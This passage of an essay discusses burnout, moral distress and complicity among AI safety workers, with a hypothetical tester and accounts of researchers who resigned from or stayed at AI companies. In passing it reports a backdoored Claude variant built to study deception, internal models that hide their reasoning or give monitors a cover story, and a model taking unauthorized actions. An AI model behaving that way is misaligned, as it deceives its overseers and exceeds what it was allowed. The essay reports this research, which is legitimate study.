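Psychologists have also studied people who give up on a goal. Carsten Wrosch and colleagues distinguish *goal disengagement*, which is letting go of a goal one can't reach, from *goal reengagement*, which is taking up another. Their *Adaptive self-regulation of unattainable goals* (2003) reports three studies of how these abilities relate to well-being. The participants were 115 students, 120 younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer.

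Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025) combined 235 studies in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*. About a third of the studies were experiments or followed people over time. People who let go of goals more readily had less stress (a correlation of −0.25), less anxiety (−0.21) and less depression (−0.14). But they were no happier or more satisfied with life, and they made less progress towards their goals (−0.15).

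Taking up a new goal looked better than letting go of an old one, since it was associated with both less distress (−0.21) and greater well-being (0.26), including a stronger sense of purpose. An earlier meta-analysis of 7,241 people, which Riddell and colleagues cite, similarly found that well-being correlated more weakly with letting go (0.08) than with taking up something new (0.19). In groups at risk of depression, though, people who let go more easily had slightly more symptoms.

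Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality, partly because journals may have published only the positive results. Most of the studies of letting go asked people how they usually respond when they have to give up a goal. Someone who can easily give up a plan to learn the violin may find it much harder to give up trying to protect humanity.

Carol's goal isn't clearly unattainable either. Giving up might make her calmer, but it wouldn't make anyone safer, and she might reasonably accept some distress for a 5% chance of success. These studies do give her a reason to have something to move on to. Riddell and colleagues count finding another route to the same larger goal as reengagement, so replacing her test with a better one would qualify.

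They also describe a theory that people suffer when they only partly give up a goal, either because they keep working on it after giving up inwardly or because they stop working on it but stay attached to it. Carol may begin to have the first problem if she stops believing that her work has any point. A researcher who leaves for a job in insurance but still reads about AI at two in the morning has the second.

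One experiment counts against the idea that cheerful people can't tell when to stop. The review *You have to let go sometimes* describes how optimistic people with a sense of control over their lives gave up sooner than others on unsolvable anagrams, provided they had another task to turn to. An anagram takes only minutes, though, so the result may not apply to a career.

Riddell and colleagues found no reliable link between letting go and the personality traits they class as helpful, which include grit. But they pooled grit with other traits, so the average could have hidden a tendency for people with grit to persist too long.

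Planning may make it easier to move on to a new goal. In six studies, people who pictured what they wanted and then what stood in the way took up new goals more readily (effect size 0.30). Some of them also made an "if this happens, I'll do that" plan. So when Carol decides in advance which result would make her drop a method, she should also decide what she will work on next.

### Ten minutes and ten years

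Very few of these studies looked at people in a situation like Carol's. Only five of the 46 climate studies measured what people did, rather than what they said they did, intended or supported. Only three of the 24 experiments followed up with participants later, and only one of the 46 studies focused on climate activists. The typical participant was a student or a member of the public who wasn't very involved in the issue and answered questions straight after reading a message.

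Hope might do little for such people but still matter a lot to an activist in her sixth year. Some psychologists think that hope mainly helps people face bad news instead of avoiding it, an effect that would appear over years rather than minutes. It's equally possible that people who have worked for six years without much hope have found other reasons to continue, and that more hope would add nothing.

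A better study would recruit several hundred people as they start work in AI safety and follow them for five years, even if they leave the field. Every few months, the researchers would ask about each person's forecast, mood and hours of work. This could show whether people usually lose hope before they start working less or only afterwards.

To find out whether hope makes the difference, the researchers would also have to change it for some people and not others. They could choose half of the participants at random and send them regular, honest reports on how other people had used their work. Lying to them about humanity's chances would be wrong. If the participants who got reports were still working harder than the others two years later, and their forecasts hadn't changed, Carol's employer would have a good reason to start sending reports. The researchers would need another experiment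 to separate the effect of hope from that of feeling useful.

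## Surveys and reports of burnout

Researchers have studied burnout in nurses, teachers and other workers since the 1970s, but nobody has followed a large group of AI safety workers for five years. The standard tool in burnout research is a questionnaire that the psychologist Christina Maslach helped develop.

*Understanding the burnout experience* (Maslach and Leiter, 2016) describes three components of burnout: exhaustion, cynicism (detachment from the work and the people it is supposed to help) and inefficacy. Carol would be exhausted if a week's holiday left her just as tired, and cynical if she stopped caring whether her test worked.

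Inefficacy is harder to judge in her case because she gives her plan an 8% chance of success. Even if she weren't burned out, she could truthfully say that she expects to achieve little. It would be more worrying if she also dismissed things she had plainly done well, such as finding a fault in a colleague's system.

Cynicism may be a worse sign than tiredness. Maslach and Leiter describe research that grouped workers by which components of burnout they had. People who were only exhausted had quite different working lives from people with all three components, while people who were only cynical were more like those with all three. So Carol, who is miserable but still cares, may be in less trouble than a cheerful colleague who has stopped caring.

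### Working conditions

Maslach and Leiter link burnout to six working conditions. The most familiar is too much work with too little time to recover. People are also at greater risk if they have little control over how they work, get too little pay or recognition, can't trust their colleagues, or have managers who treat them unfairly. The sixth is a conflict of values, where people have to do work that differs from the work they wanted to do. A researcher who joined a company to test its models, but now mostly writes reassuring reports about them, has this conflict even if her hours are reasonable.

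Researchers know much more about some of these conditions than others. The review *Burnout in nursing* found 31 studies of workload and ten of control and reward, but only nine that explicitly examined community, fairness or values. Most burnout studies question people only once, and Maslach and Leiter accept that researchers have rarely tested causes directly. For example, exhaustion may be part of the reason a nurse thinks her manager is unfair.

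Bianchi, Swingler and Schonfeld (2024), in *Burnout*, point to meta-analyses in which stress at work predicted burnout only weakly, which may explain why workplace changes alone have had limited success. They also argue that burnout is hard to tell apart from depression. Maslach and Leiter think the two are distinct because only burnout is tied to a job, but they accept that each can lead to the other.

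Bianchi and colleagues add that nobody can say how common burnout is, because nobody has established which scores indicate a serious problem. Estimates vary greatly with the definition used. Maslach and Leiter report a rate of 3–7% across various occupations under a Dutch diagnosis, but they also cite a study in which 89% of psychiatrists had either thought about or experienced a clear threat of severe burnout.

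### Moral distress and moral injury

Some strain comes from conscience rather than long hours. The philosopher Andrew Jameton, writing about nurses in 1984, used the term *moral distress* for what people feel when they know the right thing to do but can't do it. *Moral injury*, a term from work with soldiers, is the lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs.

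A tester who works 70-hour weeks until she can't think straight and no longer cares about the results is burned out. If she believes a model needs two more weeks of testing and her manager allows two days, she may feel moral distress, even if she is well rested. If the model then helps someone kill people, and years later she still can't forgive herself for approving it, she has a moral injury. A month off might ease her burnout, but it wouldn't get the model tested or undo the deaths.

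### Nurses who think their care is futile

Nurses sometimes have to give treatment they believe can't help, which puts them in a position a little like Carol's. Yekefallah, Ashktorab and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' Experiences of Futile Care at Intensive Care Units*, interviewed 25 nurses from 11 Iranian hospitals about such care. Two of the four main themes in the interviews were uselessness and wasted resources.

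Borhani, Mohammadi and Roshanzadeh (2015), in *Moral distress and perception of futile care in intensive care nurses*, surveyed 300 nurses in Kerman, Iran. Nurses who perceived more futile care also reported more moral distress, with a correlation of 0.4. But the most distressing item was a busy schedule that made their work worse, and the least distressing was starting a resuscitation that would only postpone death.

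Cancer nurses and intensive care nurses perceived the same amount of futility, 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 5. Yet cancer nurses averaged 2.6 for moral distress, compared with 4.25 for intensive care nurses. Perhaps cancer nurses more often have another goal, such as keeping a patient comfortable, so their work still has a purpose when treatment fails.

These figures are too weak to rely on heavily, partly because they include only 32 cancer nurses. The average distress score across all items was also higher than the score for the worst single item, which is impossible if both use the same scale. More experienced nurses reported less distress in Kerman, but *The relationship between futile care perception and moral distress* found the opposite among 117 intensive care nurses in Qom.

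Futile care also differs from research with poor odds. A nurse who resuscitates a dying man may be hurting him, possibly on someone else's orders. Carol's test hurts no patient, she chose it herself, and it might work. Her situation would be more like the nurse's if her employer wanted good press releases and made her keep running a test she knew was useless.

### Activists

Activists usually choose their cause, as Carol did. Paul Gorski and Cher Chen held long interviews with small groups of American social justice activists who had burned out. Many described a culture of martyrdom, in which people admired self-sacrifice and felt guilty about resting. Some blamed their burnout on the way activists treated each other. Such interviews are a good way to learn how burnout feels and what people think caused it, but they can't show how common it is or whether activists who lasted for decades had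 worked in the same culture.

### A survey of people who work on catastrophic risks

The psychology researcher Spencer Greenberg and his team asked people who work on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes which psychological problems they faced in their work. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged about 25 to 45. 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers with a large social impact, discussed the results on its podcast in 2026.

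| Problem | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median person reported six problems. About half (52%) said their difficulties harmed their work at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But Greenberg found that very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

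The 59% for burnout isn't comparable with the Dutch 3–7%. It covers people who had "some experience" of burnout, a word that Greenberg admits means different things to different people. Those who were struggling may also have been keener to answer. If 30% of all workers had experienced burnout, and they were three times as likely as the others to take part, the survey would show

(0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7) = 56%

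In the survey, 59% of respondents reported burnout and only 29% reported hopelessness or depression, so at least 30% reported burnout without either. That is more than half of those who reported burnout. So even in a field full of alarming forecasts, people often burn out without losing hope, or at least without reporting that they have.

Several people also said that their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, and a couple complained that the survey gave them no way to report that the work had improved their mental health. These accounts fit the experiments in which people became more hopeful after acting, though people who felt much worse because of the work might already have left the field.

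### The Financial Times report

On 22 September 2026, the Financial Times reported signs of serious strain at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before release. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, the newspaper's sources said several staff were on sick leave with stress and receiving counselling. They blamed tight testing schedules and worry about how fast AI was spreading and improving. The Ukrainian outlet Babel says four more sources described the effect of the deadlines to the newspaper.

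A Google DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that making AI safer felt like an "impossible task". According to SBS, the employee said many people were confused and were either quitting or taking sick leave for their mental health. Some felt they were losing control, and some felt they were building something really harmful. The employee also mentioned a staff revolt in April over the use of Google's models for classified military work.

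Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian account of the same article, quotes a former institute employee as saying that people who believe they are working on the world's most important problem can create a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture, including among managers.

These accounts are worth taking seriously, but we can't tell from them how common burnout is. Several people on sick leave could be a crisis in a team of 20 and quite ordinary in an organisation of several hundred. In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a resident at Constellation, a workplace that many AI safety organisations share, also describes a fair amount of burnout there, but this is one person's impression of one summer.

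DeepMind also had more ordinary troubles. In August, *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) reported low morale, departures and delayed models there. Employees who fear for humanity and have also missed deadlines may not know which problem is causing them to lose sleep.

### Which cause is to blame?

Overwork has the most evidence behind it. It appears in the nursing studies, the institute's testing schedules and the 68% of people who couldn't switch off. But people with gloomy forecasts may work longer hours because they are frightened. If so, a study comparing people who work 60 hours with people who work 40 would partly be comparing people with different forecasts.

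The evidence on how poor odds affect burnout is much weaker. The hopelessness figure suggests that despair isn't necessary for burnout, but someone could give humanity a 5% chance without feeling hopeless. To isolate the effect of the forecast, researchers would have to compare people who work similar hours in similar jobs but give humanity very different odds.

Carol's odds are poor partly because she can't control what companies and governments do, so lack of control is easily confused with poor odds. Research linking control to burnout is mostly about a narrower kind of control, such as whether workers can influence decisions about their own jobs. Carol may be free to choose every experiment and still have no influence over a rival country. Nobody knows whether freedom at work makes up for that lack of influence.

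Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, said on the podcast that her guilt comes partly from feeling special, as if she might be one of the few people who can make a difference. One survey respondent wrote that "'I did enough today' almost never arrives". Thinking in terms of expected value can make this guilt worse. If Carol's career lasts 80,000 hours and saves 8,000 expected lives, each hour is worth a tenth of a life, and an evening at the cinema seems to lose a quarter of a life. But by the same calculation, she has only a one in a million chance of changing the outcome, so humanity's future almost certainly doesn't depend on whether she takes the evening off.

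Doubt about the employer can probably cause distress by itself, but it isn't the only cause. The AI Security Institute tests models and doesn't sell them, yet its staff had problems too. The DeepMind employee, by contrast, described both an impossible task and a fear of building something harmful. Researchers can use interviews like these to identify possible causes, but to learn how much each one contributes, they would need to measure all five causes in the same people before any of them burned out.

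### What might help

Most advice about burnout focuses on what individuals can do, such as taking more breaks, exercising or learning to relax, although the evidence points more towards working conditions. Maslach and Leiter found very little research on whether this advice works. As of 2016, randomised trials were especially rare, and many studies had only one group of volunteers and no follow-up after the treatment ended.

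Limits on hours are therefore mainly advised rather than tested, though they make sense as a way to reduce exhaustion. Greenberg compares safety workers to athletes, who would injure themselves if they trained at full intensity every day. But the case for rest depends on how much working time burnout would take away. Suppose Carol works 2,000 hours a year and adds another 500 a year for three years, making 1,500 extra hours. If burnout would stop her from working for one year, the extra work produces a net gain in hours unless it raises her risk of burnout by more than 75 percentage points. If burnout would end her career with 35 years left, she would lose 70,000 hours, and an added risk of just over two points would cancel the gain. This calculation overstates the benefit of overwork, because it counts her fiftieth hour of the week as being as productive as her tenth.

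Shared responsibility has slightly better support, but the evidence is indirect. Maslach and Leiter describe a programme that taught health workers to treat each other with more civility. Cynicism fell and was still lower a year later. The programme didn't test shared responsibility, but it suggests that a team can change some things that a worker can't fix through exercise. An AI safety organisation could at least make sure that two people understand every important test, so that either can take sick leave without feeling that she has endangered the world.

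Intermediate goals might help with inefficacy. Carol can find out this year whether her test catches a fault that other tests miss, even though she can't yet know whether she has saved humanity. Maslach and Leiter suggest that recognition from colleagues could restore a sense of achievement, but they cite no trial of this. The goals have to be useful in their own right, because Carol will probably notice if her manager invents milestones to cheer her up.

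Greenberg also recommends choosing a few reliable news sources and ignoring the rest. He thinks constant checking keeps people anxious. His example is a friend who is terrified of flying and flies often, but only after repeatedly checking that the weather is perfect, so the friend never learns that flying in ordinary weather is safe. AI risk is different because the danger may be real, but reading another article about the same new model doesn't reduce it.

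Sick leave gives people time to recover, but it doesn't change the job they come back to. Maslach and Leiter describe a Swedish study of people on long-term leave for "work-related depression". Two kinds of group therapy helped them return to work, and neither worked better than the other. This is some evidence that treatment during leave helps, but not that leave alone does. Because burnout and depression overlap so much, Carol should also see a doctor if she thinks she is burned out. Bianchi and colleagues warn that people labelled as burned out may miss potentially life-saving treatment for depression.

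Burned-out people often change jobs, but that doesn't show they feel better afterwards. A move should help most when the trouble comes from the employer, such as an unfair manager or a product the worker thinks is dangerous. A new job won't improve Carol's forecast. Before resigning, she could ask for two months on another project with a different manager and normal hours. If she feels much better, the old job was probably a large part of the problem, and she may not need to leave the field.

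## Complicity: staying in, or leaving, an organisation that adds to the danger

A better manager and shorter hours won't help Carol much if she thinks her employer is making a catastrophe more likely. Suppose she designs her tests at a company that builds the kind of AI she fears. Her work there may help prevent the catastrophe while also bringing it closer.

### George and the weapons laboratory

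The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar problem in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and his wife's job is putting a strain on a family with small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The chemist points out that the research will go on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably advance the work faster.

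If only consequences matter, George should accept, because his family gets an income and the weapons are developed more slowly. Williams thought this reasoning left out George's own commitments. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, and he is supposed to give that up because of what another chemist would do. Williams saw this as an attack on George's *integrity*, meaning the connection between what a person does and the commitments he lives by.

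Critics call George's refusal self-indulgent. He avoids making nerve gas himself, but a keener man makes it instead, and the people who breathe it won't care about George's commitments. Williams replied in a later essay that it depends on what George is thinking about. The critics are right if he refuses because he likes being the sort of man who refuses, but if he refuses because of what the weapons do to people, he is thinking about those people.

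The reply vindicates George's motive but doesn't settle what he should do. A man who thought only about the victims might still take the job and work slowly, but he would have to deceive his colleagues for years. He would also be relying on the older chemist's word that a keener rival exists, and the older chemist has a post to fill.

### Taking part without making a difference

In February 1945, more than a thousand British and American bombers attacked Dresden and killed about 25,000 people. The city would have burned with one plane fewer, so no single crew made a difference. Christopher Kutz uses this case in *Complicity* (2000) to argue that people are accountable for what a group does together if they intentionally take part, even if their own part doesn't change the result. Otherwise nobody would be accountable for Dresden. Their feelings about taking part matter little, because a navigator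 who hates the raid and only wants to get home still intends to guide the plane to the target.

On this account, George can't excuse himself by saying that someone else would have done the work. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an OpenAI researcher with the same excuse. The researcher reasons that OpenAI will probably destroy the world even if they stay at home, and that if OpenAI closes, Google will do it. Everyone in the industry can reason like this, and together they build the thing they are afraid of. Elon Musk made a version of this argument in 2025, saying that "you can either be a spectator or a participant" and that he would rather participate. The supplement also suggests that many people in the industry have got used to enormous risks or don't quite believe their own warnings, and it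 doesn't treat the excuse as the main explanation for why they carry on.

Whether Carol takes part depends on what the joint project is. If the company can't release a model until she has tested it, her testing is a step in the release, and she takes part even if she hopes the model fails. If she works for an outside institute and publishes whatever she finds, she isn't doing the company's work. It is less clear whether a researcher inside the company takes part if nobody there reads her papers. Even where Kutz's principle clearly applies, it implies only that Carol has something to answer for, and she might still be right to stay.

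### Justified complicity

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer a way to weigh complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They consider how bad the main wrong is, how much a person contributes to it, how freely and knowingly she does so, and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. Roughly, they multiply the first three and add something for shared purpose. A person who contributes a lot can therefore be complicit without wanting the wrong to happen. Someone who contributes nothing can be blamed only for sharing the purpose. Kutz would hold a bomber crew accountable even if its bombs changed nothing.

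Lepora and Goodin discuss the refugee camps in Zaire after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. People who had organised the killing controlled the camps and took some of the aid, so relief workers knew they were feeding murderers along with everyone else. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other agencies stayed because the refugees would otherwise have gone without food and medicine. Lepora and Goodin argue that complicity counts against an act but can be outweighed, so a complicit agency can still be right to stay if it does enough good and has no less complicit way of doing it.

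Jobs inside an AI company differ a great deal by this standard. Someone who trains larger models contributes directly to making them more powerful. Someone who builds defences against bioterrorism contributes much less, and a cook in the canteen hardly at all. Knowledge of the danger also matters, so Carol, as a pessimist, is more complicit than a colleague who does the same job but sincerely believes that the risk is negligible.

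All of this assumes that the company is doing something wrong, which many people dispute. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. If he is right, the most serious charge against the companies fails. Others accept that the risk is high but think that a careful company lowers it by staying ahead of careless ones. If they are right, its staff are complicit in little wrongdoing.

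*Making Sense of the Death Race* replies with a comparison to bridges, which engineers aim to build with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure within fifty years. A 10% risk is at least 10,000 times larger, and nobody would let a builder open such a bridge just because a worse builder wanted the contract. The comparison is less damning if everyone has to cross whichever bridge opens first, but then the obvious response is to stop both builders. A company that relies on this defence should therefore be trying hard to bring about a halt that covers both itself and its competitors.

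### How safety work can add to the danger

Safety researchers helped develop *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. The technique made models politer and less likely to give dangerous advice, but also much easier to sell. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, note that techniques like this have arguably been crucial to AI's commercial success, which pays for more powerful models.

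Sterri and Skjelbred also discuss an argument by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that successful safety work could backfire. If researchers prevent small accidents, the public has fewer reasons to demand a ban on dangerous research, and a large accident may come without warning. The suggested alternative is to let some accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people be seriously harmed for such an uncertain benefit. They add that a deceptive system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, leaving no useful accident to point to. So Carol needn't feel guilty about preventing a small disaster, but she can make sure that people hear about the near misses.

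A safety team can also make its employer look more trustworthy than it is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that many of the thousands of people the company recruited came because of its responsible practices. Sukheja reports in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* that Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and that he says rivals then nearly always take more interest in those practices. This is a benefit if the practices are good. But the same reputation helps Anthropic hire people who make its models more powerful, and the safety team would still attract recruits even if the company stopped listening to it.

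These objections apply much more strongly to some safety work than to the rest. Making a model follow instructions gives the company a more saleable product, while a test that finds a serious fault gives managers a reason to delay. Carol's test is closer to the second kind, as long as the company doesn't advertise a pass and ignore a fail. She needs to know how her managers use her results, because even a moderate chance of backfiring can cancel most of a project's expected value.

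### Working where the strongest models are

The usual reply is that nobody can make powerful models safe without studying them, and only a few companies have them. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* gives an example from 2023. Evan Hubinger, then a research scientist at Anthropic, was working on a version of the company's model Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to see whether ordinary safety training would remove the deception. He worried that a model that deceived clumsily might be easy to correct while a more skilled one wasn't, which is hard to check without a capable model.

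This argument has since become stronger. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports researchers' accounts of advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or give monitors a cover story. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. Anthropic has started giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, so Carol might be able to study the strongest models without working for their developers.

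The argument for safety staff to work at a leading company also gives the company a reason to keep leading. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a LessWrong post, infers that Anthropic means to race to build the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead to work on safety. The post grants that commercial success brings political influence, and that Anthropic has probably improved some rivals' safety practices. But such a pause can last only as long as the lead, which the post expects to be less than a month.

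Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic for about two years from October 2024 and came to lead a research infrastructure team, thinks the strategy also changes the people who follow it. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how the company was at first unsure whether to do research that made models more powerful. It then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. At each stage, people who thought Anthropic was more responsible than its rivals had an altruistic reason not to fall behind.

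Zarkesh noticed that staff could justify racing only if they distrusted the other companies, so if they came to trust a rival more, they had less reason to think their own work was justified. George might have the same difficulty if he took the job and later met the keen young chemist and found that he had doubts too.

### Three people who left

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. In his letter, quoted at length in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns*, he listed work he was proud of, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that the company put into use. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, and that he had achieved what he wanted to at Anthropic. He planned to write, and perhaps to study poetry.

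In another passage, quoted in The Telegraph India's *Anthropic AI safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns*, Sharma said that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said the same of himself and of society, and in the published passages he didn't object to any particular decision by the company. His resignation is closer to Williams's idea of integrity than to a protest, because he wanted work that fitted his commitments and could say so without claiming that leaving would make AI safer.

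Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest on 8 September 2026. He had worked on *pretraining*, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. His case is easier than Carol's, because by leaving he stopped adding to the models' power and gave up no safety research. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his interview with the Wall Street Journal, he found the company's safety efforts sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI with broadly superhuman abilities unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

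Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to compete, but he worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, though it doesn't show that he is right.

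Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people, which he couldn't have planned on. Lambert points out that researchers had been resigning over safety for years without much public notice, and thinks that Coxon, who had arranged press coverage beforehand, was as surprised as anyone. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon accepted that his leaving wouldn't by itself slow the race. Someone who copies him should expect as little public attention as most resignations get.

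Zarkesh focused less on danger than on whether Anthropic did good overall. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it, and three months of conversations with outsiders made him surer. He thinks Anthropic sped up the race and made cooperation harder, but he praises it for making sacrifices, such as moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. All three people credited the company with sincere safety work, so they disagree with those who stayed mainly about whether sincere work is enough.

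### Speaking out and staying

Hubinger, who by then led Anthropic's alignment science, replied to Coxon within hours. He gave his own estimate of the risk and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company wasn't clearly on track to have one. In the post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. His colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Marks was speaking for himself and that he attributed the continued building of AI to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

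Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads the two posts as opposite answers to the same question. Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, and both feared that a rival would carry on if they stopped. Hubinger decided that this was a good enough reason to stay, but Coxon didn't.

Hubinger told the public that there is no plan, which weakened the charge that safety staff lend their company false credibility. He may have lent it real credibility instead, because a firm that lets its staff say such things looks honest, and people may trust its models more as a result. But the public learned something true from a person in a position to know, and he could go on working on the problem afterwards.

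Many others have spoken out without leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. By November, according to Mills, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

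Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with these debates, which is a lot for a news story but a tiny share of the two workforces, since Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Lambert, who talks to many lab employees, thinks a substantial group shares Coxon's views. He also finds many of them out of touch and says they work with "religious energy", so agreement among insiders is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently.

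### What the companies say

Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so harms its own interests. It had already delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security work. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Both companies had also acted before the November report. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities outpaced its safety work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some cybersecurity tests. But these were partial measures. Nolan reports that OpenAI began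 on 28 August to train a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

Amodei's broader answer is that governments should set the pace for everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's proposals for a law, which include giving evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

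These delays and pauses cost money, so they are better evidence than a promise. They show that safety concerns can change what a company does, which supports staying. But several followed break-ins to real computer systems, which would have alarmed almost any management, so they don't show that any particular employee's presence made the difference.

### What low odds change

People who stay often say that if they left, someone worse would take over and the catastrophe would follow. Carol would have to add that she expects the catastrophe even if she stays, because at 5% staying almost certainly won't prevent it. She can claim at most that her work makes survival slightly more likely.

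Her pessimism weakens the case for leaving as much as the case for staying. If she resigns, the company will probably fill her job within weeks and its rivals won't notice. So the low odds don't favour either choice, and she still has to compare the small effects of staying and leaving, neither of which she can measure.

Replacement shrinks both of them. Suppose that over her career Carol's safety work would save 8,000 expected lives, and that by making the company's products easier to sell she would cost 5,000. If nobody would replace her, staying saves 3,000. If her replacement would do 90% as much good and 90% as much harm, staying adds only a tenth of each:

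0.1 × 8,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = 300 expected lives

That is fewer than the about 400 children she could save by taking a better-paid job and giving to charity. Staff who excuse the harm they do by saying that someone else would have done it usually forget to discount the good they do for the same reason.

When the difference between staying and leaving is this small and uncertain, other reasons count for more. On Kutz's account, Carol's complicity doesn't shrink as humanity's chances fall, because it never depended on her making a difference. But the good that might justify it can become smaller, for example if her test is useful only when several unlikely things also go right. A pessimist may then need a better reason to stay than an optimist in the same job. Integrity might decide the matter for Carol, as it did for George, and so might her family's need for a salary.

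Someone who cares only about consequences would deny all this and say that even one life saved in expectation is enough to decide the question. But she can't apply that rule, because she can't tell whether the expected result is 300 lives saved or 300 lives lost.

Low odds matter less in a job like Sharma's, because his defences could stop a terrorist next year even if humanity loses control of AI later.

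### Fixing the tests in advance

Zarkesh says he didn't appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. Carol will probably be no better at spotting hers, so she should decide in advance what would make her leave, as she should with dropping a method. Ideally she would do this before she joins, or at least before there is a crisis and a large block of her shares is about to vest.

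She could start by working out how much influence she has over releases. Very few employees can veto a release, but some can delay one, and others can only write a memo. She can't judge this from her job title, so she could ask what happened the last time a model failed a safety test. If the company fixed the fault or postponed the release, her work has some influence. If it released the model on schedule and only mentioned the fault deep in a long report, her work would mainly add to the documentation.

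Carol's freedom to speak publicly matters nearly as much. Hubinger and Marks could say that their field had no reliable solution, but both lead teams, and a junior tester might be punished for saying the same. Carol should find out what her contract forbids and whether she could warn a regulator about a result that her managers wanted to keep quiet. If she can neither stop a release nor tell anyone about it, she has little besides the research itself to weigh against her complicity.

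An employee who does safety work should set conditions for leaving that an outsider could check. "If the company stops caring about safety" would not work, because no company will announce that it has. She might instead decide to resign if her employer releases a model that failed her test without first fixing the fault, or if her team's findings change no decisions for a year.

Companies have found such promises hard to keep. In 2023, Anthropic said it would define its fourth level of risk, including the warning signs to test for, by the time it built a model at the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's protections without having published detailed tests for the fourth. A spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed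 how the levels worked. Zarkesh adds that the company later removed a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

Carol may learn something that justifies changing her rule. If she changes it, she should keep the old version and explain the change to a friend outside the industry before the rule is due to apply. If she has changed the rule three times and each change let her keep her job, the friend should point that out.

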